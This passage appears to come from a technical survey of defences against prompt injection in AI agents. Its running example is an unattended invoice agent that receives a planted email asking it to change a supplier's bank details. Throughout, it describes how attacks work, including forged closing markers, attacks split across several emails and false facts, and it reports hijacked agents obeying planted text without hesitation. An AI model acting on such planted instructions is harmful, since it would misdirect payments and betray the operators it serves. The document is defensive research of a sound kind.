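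There is a good case for training models this way even if some attacks still succeed. Companies already employ clerks who sometimes pay a false invoice, and they plan for the loss. A developer that discovers a new attack can retrain its model and protect every customer at once, which no employer can do with its staff. Self-play may also keep improving defences, because each stronger defender gives the next attacker a harder opponent to learn from. OpenAI calls this a "flywheel" but concedes that robustness "remains far from solved".

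Training makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them, and an attacker can search for wording that still works. A parameterised query, by contrast, stops a database from running a visitor's input as a command, whatever the visitor types. Attackers can also practise on a simulated agent, as GPT-Red did before it attacked a real vending-machine agent. The comparison with a clerk fails here because nobody can rehearse a fraud thousands of times on an exact copy of a clerk.

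Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that training alone is enough, and both add other safeguards. The practical disagreement is over how much an operator should let an agent do because its attack success rate is low. That depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If a hijacked agent can only mislabel an email, a falling rate may be enough. If it can redirect a supplier's payments, the company needs something close to the earlier target of one failure in 100,000 hostile emails. GPT-5.6's rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks could be up to 4,000 times that. Most fraudsters are less capable than GPT-Red, so the real shortfall is probably smaller, but no published test measures it. The company should choose the better-trained model and still remove its permission to edit bank details.

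## Adding instructions, markers and detectors around the model

Most companies can't retrain the model they buy, but they can change what it reads and check what it proposes to do. The usual additions act at different points in the agent loop:

- A warning in the prompt tells the model to follow the user's task and disregard instructions in anything it reads along the way.
- Markers show the model where untrusted text begins and ends.
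- Rewriting passes untrusted text through a model that turns it into neutral statements before the agent sees it.
- A guard model, separate from the agent's own, inspects incoming text or a proposed action, and the harness blocks whatever it flags.
- A causal check starts once the agent has proposed an action, and tests whether the user's request or something the agent read led to it.

None of these additions takes away a permission.

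### Warnings, markers and rewriting

In a separate part of INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues tested all of these except causal checks. For the warning, they put the user's task in brackets at the start of the run and told the model to follow only the bracketed text. The harness then added a short reminder after every tool result. These reminders probably help in a long job, because a single warning may end up far from the text it concerns or disappear when the harness summarises the conversation.

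The invoice agent could not use this wording unchanged because it has to act on payment requests in its emails. A narrower warning would tell it to treat each email as a set of claims to check against the order.

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The harness can put a label before and after the text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. INFUSE used labels that named the source, such as a file, and added a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data. The model can ignore these labels, just as it can ignore role labels. An attacker who knows the closing label can also copy it into an email and keep writing as though the untrusted text had ended.

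In the rewriting defence, the agent's own model first rewrote each tool result, with instructions to remove commands but leave code, file paths and numbers unchanged. This exposes the rewriting model to the planted text too. Rewriting, like summarising, can also turn an instruction into a false statement. For example, a neutral version of email 119 might read "The company has approved a change of bank details for this supplier".

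### INFUSE's comparison

The researchers tested these defences with five models on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they chose because undefended agents did badly on them. Because of this selection, the undefended hijack rate was 58.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent across the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Runs hijacked | Reported changes in legitimate tasks completed, in percentage points |
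|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Warning with reminders | 14.3% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite +42.4, GPT-4o mini +8.6, Gemma 3 12B −16.9 |
| Markers | 25.7% | GPT-4o mini −3.6, Gemma 3 12B −18.3 |
| Rewriting | 41.9% | |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% | |

The warning is easy to add and had the largest effect. In one run with the warning, GPT-4o mini was measuring disk usage when a directory listing contained a claim that it first had to create an administrator account. It ignored the claim and went on measuring. Markers lowered the hijack rate for all five models, but rewriting raised it for two, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5 14B.

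The changes in completed tasks all come from runs with an attack. Gemini's large gain is probably because the warning kept attacks from disrupting its work. The experiment had no attack-free runs with the defences on, so it cannot show how much a warning would hinder the invoice agent on a night without attacks.

Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are general safety models for chat, and the researchers used them for a task outside their usual work, detecting attempts in tool results to override the assistant's instructions. Their poor results are weak evidence about detectors trained on injections, or about the safeguards developers add to their own products, which did much better in Anthropic's browser tests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one specialised detector cut the success of a persistent, multi-step injection against GPT-4o mini from 98 to 36 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks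 the agent completed with no attack under way from 62 to 24 per cent.

For four of the five models, the warning, markers and rewriting were tested on only seven of the ten tasks, so the comparison with the guard models is somewhat rough. More importantly, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to any defence. Adaptive attacks have beaten spotlighting and several detectors almost completely, so 14.3 per cent best describes the rate for an attacker who doesn't know about the warning or doesn't try to work around it.

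### Defences that increased the risk

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reports defences backfiring, as rewriting did in INFUSE. The study tested six defences on nine open models doing simulated banking tasks. It concludes that several made agents more susceptible to hijacking, and suggests that the extra text distracts the model. In one example, repeating the user's request after untrusted text raised Qwen3 14B's hijack rate by about one point, from 81.9 per cent. That difference is about six of 576 scenarios and could easily be chance.

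Zhang and colleagues found a much larger increase. In their comparison, markers raised the success rate of an attack posing as an urgent user message from 33 to 49 per cent, over several hundred cases on GPT-4o. The same markers reduced the success rate of another attack, which imitated a tool's documentation, from 30 to 21 per cent. Because a marker can make an agent less secure, an operator should test the agent with and without it, using more than one kind of attack.

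Zhu and colleagues also looked at what hijacked agents wrote before they acted. Qwen2.5 14B complied with no sign of hesitation in about two-thirds of its hijacks and voiced clear resistance in only 6 per cent. A detector that searched the agent's reasoning for words such as "suspicious" would miss nearly all of these attacks. A detector that read the model's internal activity just before each tool call was highly accurate, but customers of a commercial model usually don't have access to that activity.

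### Working out what caused an action

Because email 119 reads like ordinary business, a causal check avoids judging the text and measures how much the agent's proposed action depends on it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this by leaving out one piece of the prompt at a time. For a proposed action *Y* and a piece of text *X*, the influence of *X* is:

influence of *X* = log P(*Y* given the whole prompt) − log P(*Y* given the prompt without *X*)

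The check applies only to actions the operator has listed as sensitive, and divides each influence by the length of the action. It flags a piece of untrusted text if:

influence of the text > influence of the user's request − τ

The threshold τ is normally zero, so the check flags any text with more influence than the user. A higher value flags more text.

Suppose the invoice agent has read email 119 and proposes to change the supplier's bank details. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

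| Text left out | Probability that the agent proposes the change | Influence of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | |
| The finance manager's request | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| The order record | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Email 119 | 0.001 | 6.40 |

Dividing by length would not change the ranking. The proposal depends almost entirely on the email, so the check flags it. A second model then rewrites the email to remove the instruction. The harness also blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading the email, because it may already contain arguments for the change. The agent then chooses again from the cleaned prompt. When Kim and colleagues left out the blanking step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent.

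Commercial models generally don't provide the probabilities the check needs, so a smaller open model estimates them. In the researchers' tests, models with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the ideal.

For the genuine invoice in email 118, the agent proposes a payment of £1,240 with the merchant's invoice number. It could hardly guess that number without the email, so the probability of that exact tool call falls sharply when the email is removed. Removing the manager's general request may lower it much less, since an invoice with a matching order suggests payment anyway. The check would then flag an honest email. This is less of a problem when a user asks an agent to send £50 to a named friend, because the request contains the details. The finance manager's request leaves the details to the emails, so the check might flag most of the night's payments. Each flag would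 require a rewrite and a fresh decision, and the rewrite might lose a figure the agent needs.

Published results for CausalArmor conflict. On DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and alters a shop's database, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 per cent. The agent completed 71 per cent of its tasks when not under attack, down from 74. But when Zhang and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with other models, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the defence intervened in 45 to 66 per cent of harmless tasks. They were comparing it with their own product, so an independent test would be useful.

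An attacker could also exploit the fact that the method leaves out only one text at a time. If two emails give the same false instruction, removing either one leaves the other to support the action, so each may appear to have little influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that spreading an attack over several texts could weaken the signal, though they think doing so would be difficult in practice. They also advise operators to keep secret which smaller model they use, since attackers could practise on a copy.

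### Replaying the decision

AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, removes only the passages that try to direct the agent, and leaves the rest of the email in place. On email 119 it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes to change the bank details, and the harness holds the tool call.
2. The harness replays the decision with a question in place of the manager's request. The question is whether the text tries to control the agent and, if so, which words do it and what action they call for. The model quotes the planted paragraph.
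3. The harness removes the quoted words and replays both versions, one with the manager's request and one with the question. With the request restored, the model proposes a payment to the account on file.
4. The change of bank details has disappeared along with the paragraph, so the harness treats it as the attacker's action. It keeps the cleaned email and lets the agent continue.

The harness does not execute any tool calls made during the replays. For email 118 there should be nothing to remove, and the payment would go ahead. AgentSentry also compares its scores across three successive tool results, to catch an agent drifting from the user's task before it proposes anything harmful.

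With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested. It intervened in 2 to 5 per cent of harmless tasks and raised the average time those tasks took from 17 to 38 seconds.

The researchers then built a harder test, with delayed triggers, poisoned memory and attacks spread over several sources. It had 96 attacks, which ran over 3, 6, 12 or 24 steps. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry and 37 against CausalArmor. AgentSentry also intervened in nine of 96 matching harmless jobs. Its protection weakened the longer the evidence had to persist, but Zhang and colleagues do not give a rate for each length, and with only 24 attacks at each length the rates would be imprecise. Of the 48 attacks meant to make the agent gather too much data before an otherwise authorised message, seven succeeded with the comparison across tool results and 43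 without it.

Even 24 steps covers only four or five emails for the invoice agent. AgentSentry keeps a record of a suspicious action for three tool results, so if an instruction in email 20 takes effect at email 350, the record will have expired well over a thousand tool results earlier. The defence can still catch the attack if the planted words are in the model's context when it acts. If a summary has replaced them with a plain statement, there may be no instruction left to find.

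False facts are another stated limit of AgentSentry. The researchers designed 36 attacks to target how it works, and 19 of them succeeded against an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped all but two. In both, the attacker supplied a false recipient as ordinary information, with no instruction attached. For the invoice agent, this would be an invoice that lists the attacker's account number. Replaying the decision can show that the payment depends on the invoice, but not that the account number is false. The other stated limits are that attacker text can remain elsewhere in the prompt and that cleaning can remove something the job needs, which is most likely when useful and malicious content share a sentence.

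### A separate memory for the whole run

ShadowMem, the defence by Wang and colleagues, keeps security notes that the agent never sees. After each step, a small model updates them with the user's intent and any warning signs. Before the next action, the same model reads the notes, approves or rejects the proposed action, and gives a reason. A rejection stops the run. In principle, the notes could help the model connect three emails that look harmless separately: one about a merger, one about paperwork and one with a new account number.

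The small model needs training for this. Before training, it stopped every injection in the test but also rejected nearly everything else, so the GPT-4o mini agent it was guarding completed only 5 per cent of its ordinary tasks. After training, 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59.5 per cent of its tasks, close to the 62.2 per cent it managed without any defence. The persistent injection that had succeeded 98 per cent of the time never worked. These results somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the training and test cases were random halves of one pool, so the test repeated attack types the model had already seen.

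Injections failed even when attackers could read both the notes and the reasons for each rejection. The injections did not change the user's original request, so the small model could compare every action with it. When the attacker was the user, up to 25 per cent of attacks succeeded, usually by giving an innocent explanation in advance for everything the notes would record. The invoice agent could have the same weakness if a clerk pasted a supplier's email into the nightly goal.

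The injection tests had at most 18 tool calls, and the researchers did not cover memory poisoning or gradual changes of goal. Training also penalised notes longer than 2,500 characters. Over a full night of 400 emails, that allows about six characters per email, so the small model would have to discard almost everything, including details that might matter later.

### False alarms and missed attacks

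Suppose a detector inspects 2,000 tool results a night and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms. If each alarm stops the invoice agent and nobody is there to restart it, the first one ends the night's work, on average after 100 tool results, or around the 20th email. If the errors are independent, the chance of a night without a false alarm is about two in a billion.

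Most of the alarms will also be false. If four of the night's emails are hostile and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, it raises an average of 3.6 genuine alarms alongside the 20 false ones. Staff may stop reading the alarms carefully if about six out of seven are false.

The company can make the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The next table uses invented detection rates. It keeps the earlier assumptions of 1,000 hostile emails a year and a 0.5 per cent chance of a hijack for each one the agent reads.

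| Setting | Harmless results flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms a night | Hostile emails missed a year | Chance of a hijack within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 90% | 20 | 100 | 39% |
| Medium | 0.1% | 70% | 2 | 300 | 78% |
| Lenient | 0.01% | 40% | 0.2 | 600 | 95% |
| No detector | | | 0 | 1,000 | 99% |

Only the lenient setting lets the agent finish its work on most nights, but it barely reduces the yearly risk of a hijack. Even the strict setting leaves a 39 per cent chance, or more if the emails it misses are more dangerous than those it catches.

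How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on what the harness does next. If it sets the flagged email aside for a clerk and moves on, 20 false alarms leave staff to handle up to 5 per cent of the mail themselves, which many accounts departments could accept. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar choice on 560 attacked office tasks. The agent completed 92 per cent of them when AgentSentry cleaned the text and continued, but only 55 per cent when it stopped at each alarm. No attack succeeded either way.

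Their false-alarm rates also give a rough idea of the workload. If each email resembled a harmless AgentDojo task, AgentSentry would intervene on between 8 and 21 of the 400 emails. At the rate in the longer test, the number would be about 38. A trained text detector in the same comparison intervened in 61 to 65 per cent of harmless tasks, which would be about 250 emails a night.

A company can easily measure the detector's false-alarm rate by running it on the company's old mail without letting it block anything. Five ordinary nights provide 10,000 tool results, enough to tell a rate of 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. The share of attacks the detector misses is harder to measure, because testers have to write emails designed to get past it.

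## Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

If a detector catches nine hostile emails in ten, the invoice agent can still act on the tenth. Some researchers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes hijack the model, and put the protection in ordinary code around it. For example, code that compares two account numbers gives the same result however persuasive the email was.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) provides the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The agent's output must also be safe, because a link in it could leak data and a sentence could mislead another agent. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this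 standard. They recommend building agents for particular jobs instead, even though such agents can't do arbitrary ones.

### Six patterns and the jobs they suit

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Suitable jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request | Customer service bots that link to an order or a settings page |
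| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the contents of those calls, such as the body of an email | Email and calendar assistants |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and code or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document | Screening CVs, summarising reviews, sorting files |
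| Dual LLM | A privileged model has tools but sees no untrusted text; a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the values the quarantined model returns | Booking and email assistants |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined model | Falsify the values the program handles | The same assistants, when the job has several steps |
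| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into, say, a database query | Affect the query, but not how the model words the answer | Public chatbots, where the user may be the attacker |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent, similar to the invoice agent, that searches a folder for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but a forger could achieve that anyway by writing a fake one. The file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. If the invoice agent read each email this way, a sentence planted in email 20 could not affect the payment for email 350.

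A fixed plan gives little protection if the tools in it are powerful. For example, if an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, planted text can still cause it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

### CaMeL on the invoice agent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also tracks where each value came from. It fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the flaw with a request to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send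 the document there.

On the invoice agent, CaMeL would begin with the finance manager's request. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the emails, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might look like this:

```
for email in read_emails("tonight"):
    invoice = extract(email, ["order_number", "amount"])
    order = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)
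    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
        draft_payment(order.account, invoice.amount)
    else:
        set_aside_for_clerk(email)
```

The `extract` line calls the quarantined model, which reads one email and returns an order number and an amount. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and these records to a policy, which is code that returns "allow" or "deny".

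With this program, email 119 cannot change the supplier's bank details. The planning model finished writing the program before anything opened the mail, and no line in it edits a supplier record. The planted paragraph may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools. Provided the interpreter has no exploitable bugs, a thousand hostile emails a year are no more likely than one to add a line to the program.

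If the planning model had mistakenly taken the account number from the invoice too, the dual LLM pattern would have let the payment to the attacker's account through. CaMeL would have tagged the number as coming from an email, and its policy would have denied the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it.

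If the policy rejected every value an outsider had influenced, it would block all 400 payments, because even the account on file depends partly on the email, which supplied the order number the program used to find it. The policy should instead require the account number to come from the accounting system, but let the email determine which order the program looks up. A supplier could still quote another firm's order number, but the money would go to that firm.

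### An attack CaMeL permits

Suppose a repair firm has an order with no fixed price, and the company's policy allows the amount to come from the firm's own invoice. The firm does £1,240 of work and bills for £1,420. CaMeL drafts the payment because the account is the one on file and the amount came from the permitted source. The same would happen if a planted sentence made the quarantined model misread the amount. CaMeL records where a number came from but doesn't check whether it is correct. If the order states a price, the comparison in the program catches the error. Otherwise, the company needs a spending limit or a clerk who knows what the repair should cost.

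In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted text cannot corrupt the values in those calls or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs. Separating the two models guarantees only control flow integrity, and data flow security depends on the policies.

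An attacker can therefore try to steer the program into a branch that already exists. In the researchers' demonstration, a browsing agent's plan included a routine step for closing cookie notices, and the agent clicked on an advert disguised as one. The problem would be much worse for the invoice agent if its planning model had added a branch that updated the supplier's record whenever an email reported new bank details. Email 119 would then succeed just by making a false statement. The company should read the program before using it, and should not give the planning model access to the tool for editing supplier records.

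CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the gaps in CaMeL's protection, along with manipulated output and side channels, which leak information indirectly. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the nightly goal, the supplier's words reach the planning model before it writes the program.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that an agent with CaMeL performs tasks about as well as one without it. The agent is slower with CaMeL, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing a program, running it in the special interpreter, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model for each piece of untrusted text. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who receive too many approval requests may start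 agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that needing users to think about policies makes him "deeply nervous".

### Progent's permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent loop unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. The rules cover both the tool and its arguments. For the invoice agent, one rule could allow draft payments only to listed accounts and below a set amount, and another could forbid any edit to a supplier record. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns an error message so the agent can carry on with the rest of the job.

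A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Those changes are a risk, because the model that proposes them reads the same untrusted text as the agent. Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that the rules *P* allow. The solver determines whether, for the new rules *P*′:

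*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically adopts new rules if they allow nothing that the old ones did not. It requires approval for rules that would give the agent a new permission, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs new permissions to read the emails and to post. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also need a new permission. The solver can detect that both tasks expand the agent's permissions, but whoever approves the expansions has to recognise which one is legitimate.

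With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little effect on the number of tasks completed. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so this result does not depend on the solver's guarantee. When the first set of rules stayed unchanged, the rate was 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of changes needed a decision. If the invoice agent's rules changed once per email, that would mean about 24 decisions a night, and nobody would be there to make them. An operator can set Progent to refuse all expansions overnight, but any email that needed one would have to wait until morning.

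*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The revised version of Progent addresses this with an approval step, unless the operator has switched on automatic approval. The guarantee still does not show that the initial rules were strict enough, or cover attacks that stay within the permissions the job needs. For example, a supplier who inflates a bill by less than the spending limit would break no rule.

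### ROPE's checks on origin

ROPE, which Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, proposed, tracks the origin of text as CaMeL does but does not make the agent follow a fixed program. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out. They mark each argument through which an attacker could do harm, such as the account in a payment, and give it a default rule about where its value may come from.
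2. At the start of a job, a model called the router reads the user's request and adjusts the rules to suit it. The router never sees anything an outsider wrote.
3. As the agent works, a labelling program records where each piece of text came from. It uses evidence from the platform, such as an authenticated sender address, and ignores whatever the text claims about itself.
4. Before each listed tool runs, a verifier checks that every value with an origin rule appears, whole, in text from a source the rule accepts.

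The strictest origin rule accepts only values from the user's request and identity. A second rule also accepts values from an authenticated source that the request names, and a third accepts values from the request or from protected fields in the user's records. The verifier matches only whole values, so an attacker cannot use a trusted text that mentions "notevil.com" to justify sending data to "evil.com".

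For the invoice agent, the account in a payment would have to appear in the company's accounting records. The attacker's account appears only in email 119, so the verifier would block the payment. Rewording it would make no difference, because the verifier does not check the email's wording.

Ma and colleagues also address false information that becomes trusted once it is stored. If the agent could copy the attacker's bank details from an email into the supplier's record, they would count as trusted the next time the agent read the record. Their proof rules this out if the check on writing to a protected field is at least as strict as any later check on a value taken from it. An operator who let the agent edit bank details freely but restricted its payments would break this condition.

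The proof guarantees that any value the verifier accepts under an origin rule appears in a source the rule permits. It assumes that the platform's labels are correct, the protected records start out clean, and the developers' list is complete. An attacker may still get the agent to choose the wrong value from a permitted source, such as a different supplier's account. Authentication also doesn't ensure that a sender is honest. If the finance manager's request named a supplier as a source for new bank details, a thief who had taken over that supplier's mailbox could provide them.

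Some arguments, such as the text of a message, have no origin rule because the agent is meant to write them itself. Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 non-adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user and involved no tool. In another 21, it was in content the agent sent to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let text that outsiders could write entirely determine a sensitive value.

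### Results against attacks that take several steps

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on task injection attacks from AgentLAB, each of which is spread across several things the agent reads. They ran about 250 attacks on each of three models. All figures are percentages.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with no defence | 71.0 | 28.7 | 69.8 |
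| Attacks that succeeded against ROPE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed under attack with ROPE | 40.9 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Tasks completed under attack with the best rival that also stopped every attack | 31.0 | 35.4 | 15.5 |

Progent let through 8.7 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o mini and 15.1 per cent on Qwen3. DRIFT, which plans from the user's request and has a model judge any departure from the plan, let through 10.7 and 25.4 per cent on the same models. MELON, which runs the agent twice, stopped almost all the attacks, but the agent completed only 14 to 27 per cent of its tasks under attack. Without a defence or an attack, the three models completed between 60.5 and 86.8 per cent of their tasks, so ROPE probably also reduces task completion substantially.

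With no successes in 250 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the formula for clean test results. The design also gives a reason to expect a very low rate, because the account number still comes from the attacker even when the attack is spread over several emails. The test did not cover the other attacks in AgentLAB, such as gradual changes of goal and memory poisoning. A false note that led the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, for example, would contain no value that ROPE rejects.

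### Jobs where the plan depends on what the agent reads

The program for the invoice agent works because the steps are the same for nearly every email. Many jobs are less predictable. A user might ask an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, or a bank might interrupt a payment to ask for a code it has just emailed to the user. The agent can't plan these steps before it reads the email or the bank's message.

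*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. Designs that fix the plan in advance therefore do well on AgentDojo, even if they would make agents much less useful on other tasks. *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks cover shopping, software management and daily life, and all require replanning. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores all instructions in outside text will fail. The table gives percentages for four of the twelve models tested.

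| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed with no attack: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 53.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 51.7 | 0 | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4 | 65.0 | 0 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the twelve models, and no attacks succeeded against it, as would be true of an agent that did nothing. Its zero completion rate is a fair result for open-ended work but a poor guide to its value on predictable jobs, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out. Progent failed because, with more than 30 tools to choose from, it tended to assign the wrong permissions, and the mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. DRIFT, which three of the researchers had built themselves, also failed.

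The researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because otherwise they often stopped to ask, which would have counted as failure. This is realistic for an overnight run, but it removes the person some of these designs rely on for difficult cases.

In these tests, the defences seem to do more harm than good for the two newer models in the table. Progent cut the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent, but it also reduced the number of tasks the model completed by more than three-quarters. Li and colleagues warn that their attacks are weak against recent models. When they wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the rate for undefended Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0 per cent, and more persistent attackers would presumably do better. The low rates are evidence that these models resist familiar attacks, but they do not guarantee security.

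ROPE did better on the same tasks because it does not fix the sequence of tool calls. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of them, compared with 46.7 per cent without a defence, while the attack success rate fell from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a software project. DRIFT refused the first step because it was not in the plan, while ROPE allowed the steps and checked the sensitive values in them. Adaptive attacks had little effect on ROPE but raised the attack success rate against DRIFT on Qwen3 from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent.

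Those results depend on a capable router, for which Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper routers loosened the rules more often, which let up to 5.8 per cent of attacks through. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule brought the rate back to zero, but the agent then completed only 15 to 18 per cent of its tasks. Three of ROPE's designers also worked on AgentDyn, so the comparison is not independent.

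### How the designers respond

Two of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, worked with Foerster and colleagues to adapt it to agents that operate a computer screen. They accept that the approach has fundamental limits when untrusted data specifies which actions the job needs. In response, they have the planning model write a much larger plan before it sees the screen, as a program with a branch for each situation it can predict. A quarantined model then identifies which situation has arisen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

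On OSWorld, a benchmark of office and browser tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve without the protection. The study counts a task as completed if any of a given number of attempts succeeds, so its higher scores depend on somebody being able to pick out the attempt that worked. The method handles surprises a planner can anticipate, such as a cookie notice, but it would not help with John's email, where nobody can list the possible instructions in advance.

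Kim and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, question whether permanent restrictions are worthwhile. They argue that designs such as CaMeL restrict and slow agents all the time, even though most agents spend most of their time on material that contains no attack. They prefer a causal check that intervenes only when outside text seems to be driving a sensitive action. This interferes less with routine work, but the check is probabilistic and may miss an attack. That may be good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, while a company that could lose a supplier's payment has more reason to accept the restrictions.

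Coding agents are harder to protect. Rules such as Progent's and ROPE's work best when each tool has separate, named arguments, so that code can find the destination of a payment and check it. The terminal agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested had one tool, which ran any shell command. A web address or a password can appear almost anywhere in such a command and can be disguised in many ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving a coding agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, for example with method names limited to 30 characters. The agent would then lose the explanations and examples that programmers find most useful in documentation.

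The failures of these designs can be acceptable for the invoice agent. In one of ROPE's failures, a user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The bill was genuine, but ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The invoice agent would likewise refuse to pay the first invoice from a new supplier, which an accounts department would want a clerk to check anyway.

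The company could therefore have a developer write and review the program once, use a separate quarantined model to read each email, and leave any email the program can't process to a clerk. For example, some suppliers will ask the agent to fetch an invoice from a website or will leave out the order number. The company could run the program on a month of old mail, with payments switched off, to see how many of the 400 emails a clerk would have to handle each morning.

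## Approvals, records and recovery during an unattended run

The company has to choose a few of the invoice agent's actions that need a person's approval and let the rest go ahead. The agent makes more than 2,000 tool calls a night, and if every call needed approval, work would stop at the first one because nobody is in the office. Without any approvals, a hijacked agent could go on drafting harmful payments until morning.

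### Choosing which actions wait

A workable rule is to let an action run at once if the company can easily undo it. An action that is hard to undo should wait for approval if the possible loss exceeds a set limit, or if an outsider's text determined who receives the money or data. Ordinary code should apply the rule rather than the model, because a hijacked model could exempt its own payments.

As with CaMeL's policies, the condition about outsiders has to be narrow, or it would hold all 400 payments. The code should check only where the recipient's account number came from. With invented limits, the rules might look like this:

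| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Look up an order, or set an email aside | Runs at once |
| Save a note | Runs at once; the harness records which email it came from |
| Pay up to £2,000 to the account on file, matching an order | The agent drafts it at once; the bank sends the money 24 hours later |
| Pay more than £2,000, or take a supplier's total for the week above £5,000 | Waits for a clerk |
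| Pay an invoice whose order has no fixed price | Waits for a clerk |
| Pay a new supplier or a new account | Waits until a clerk has telephoned the supplier |

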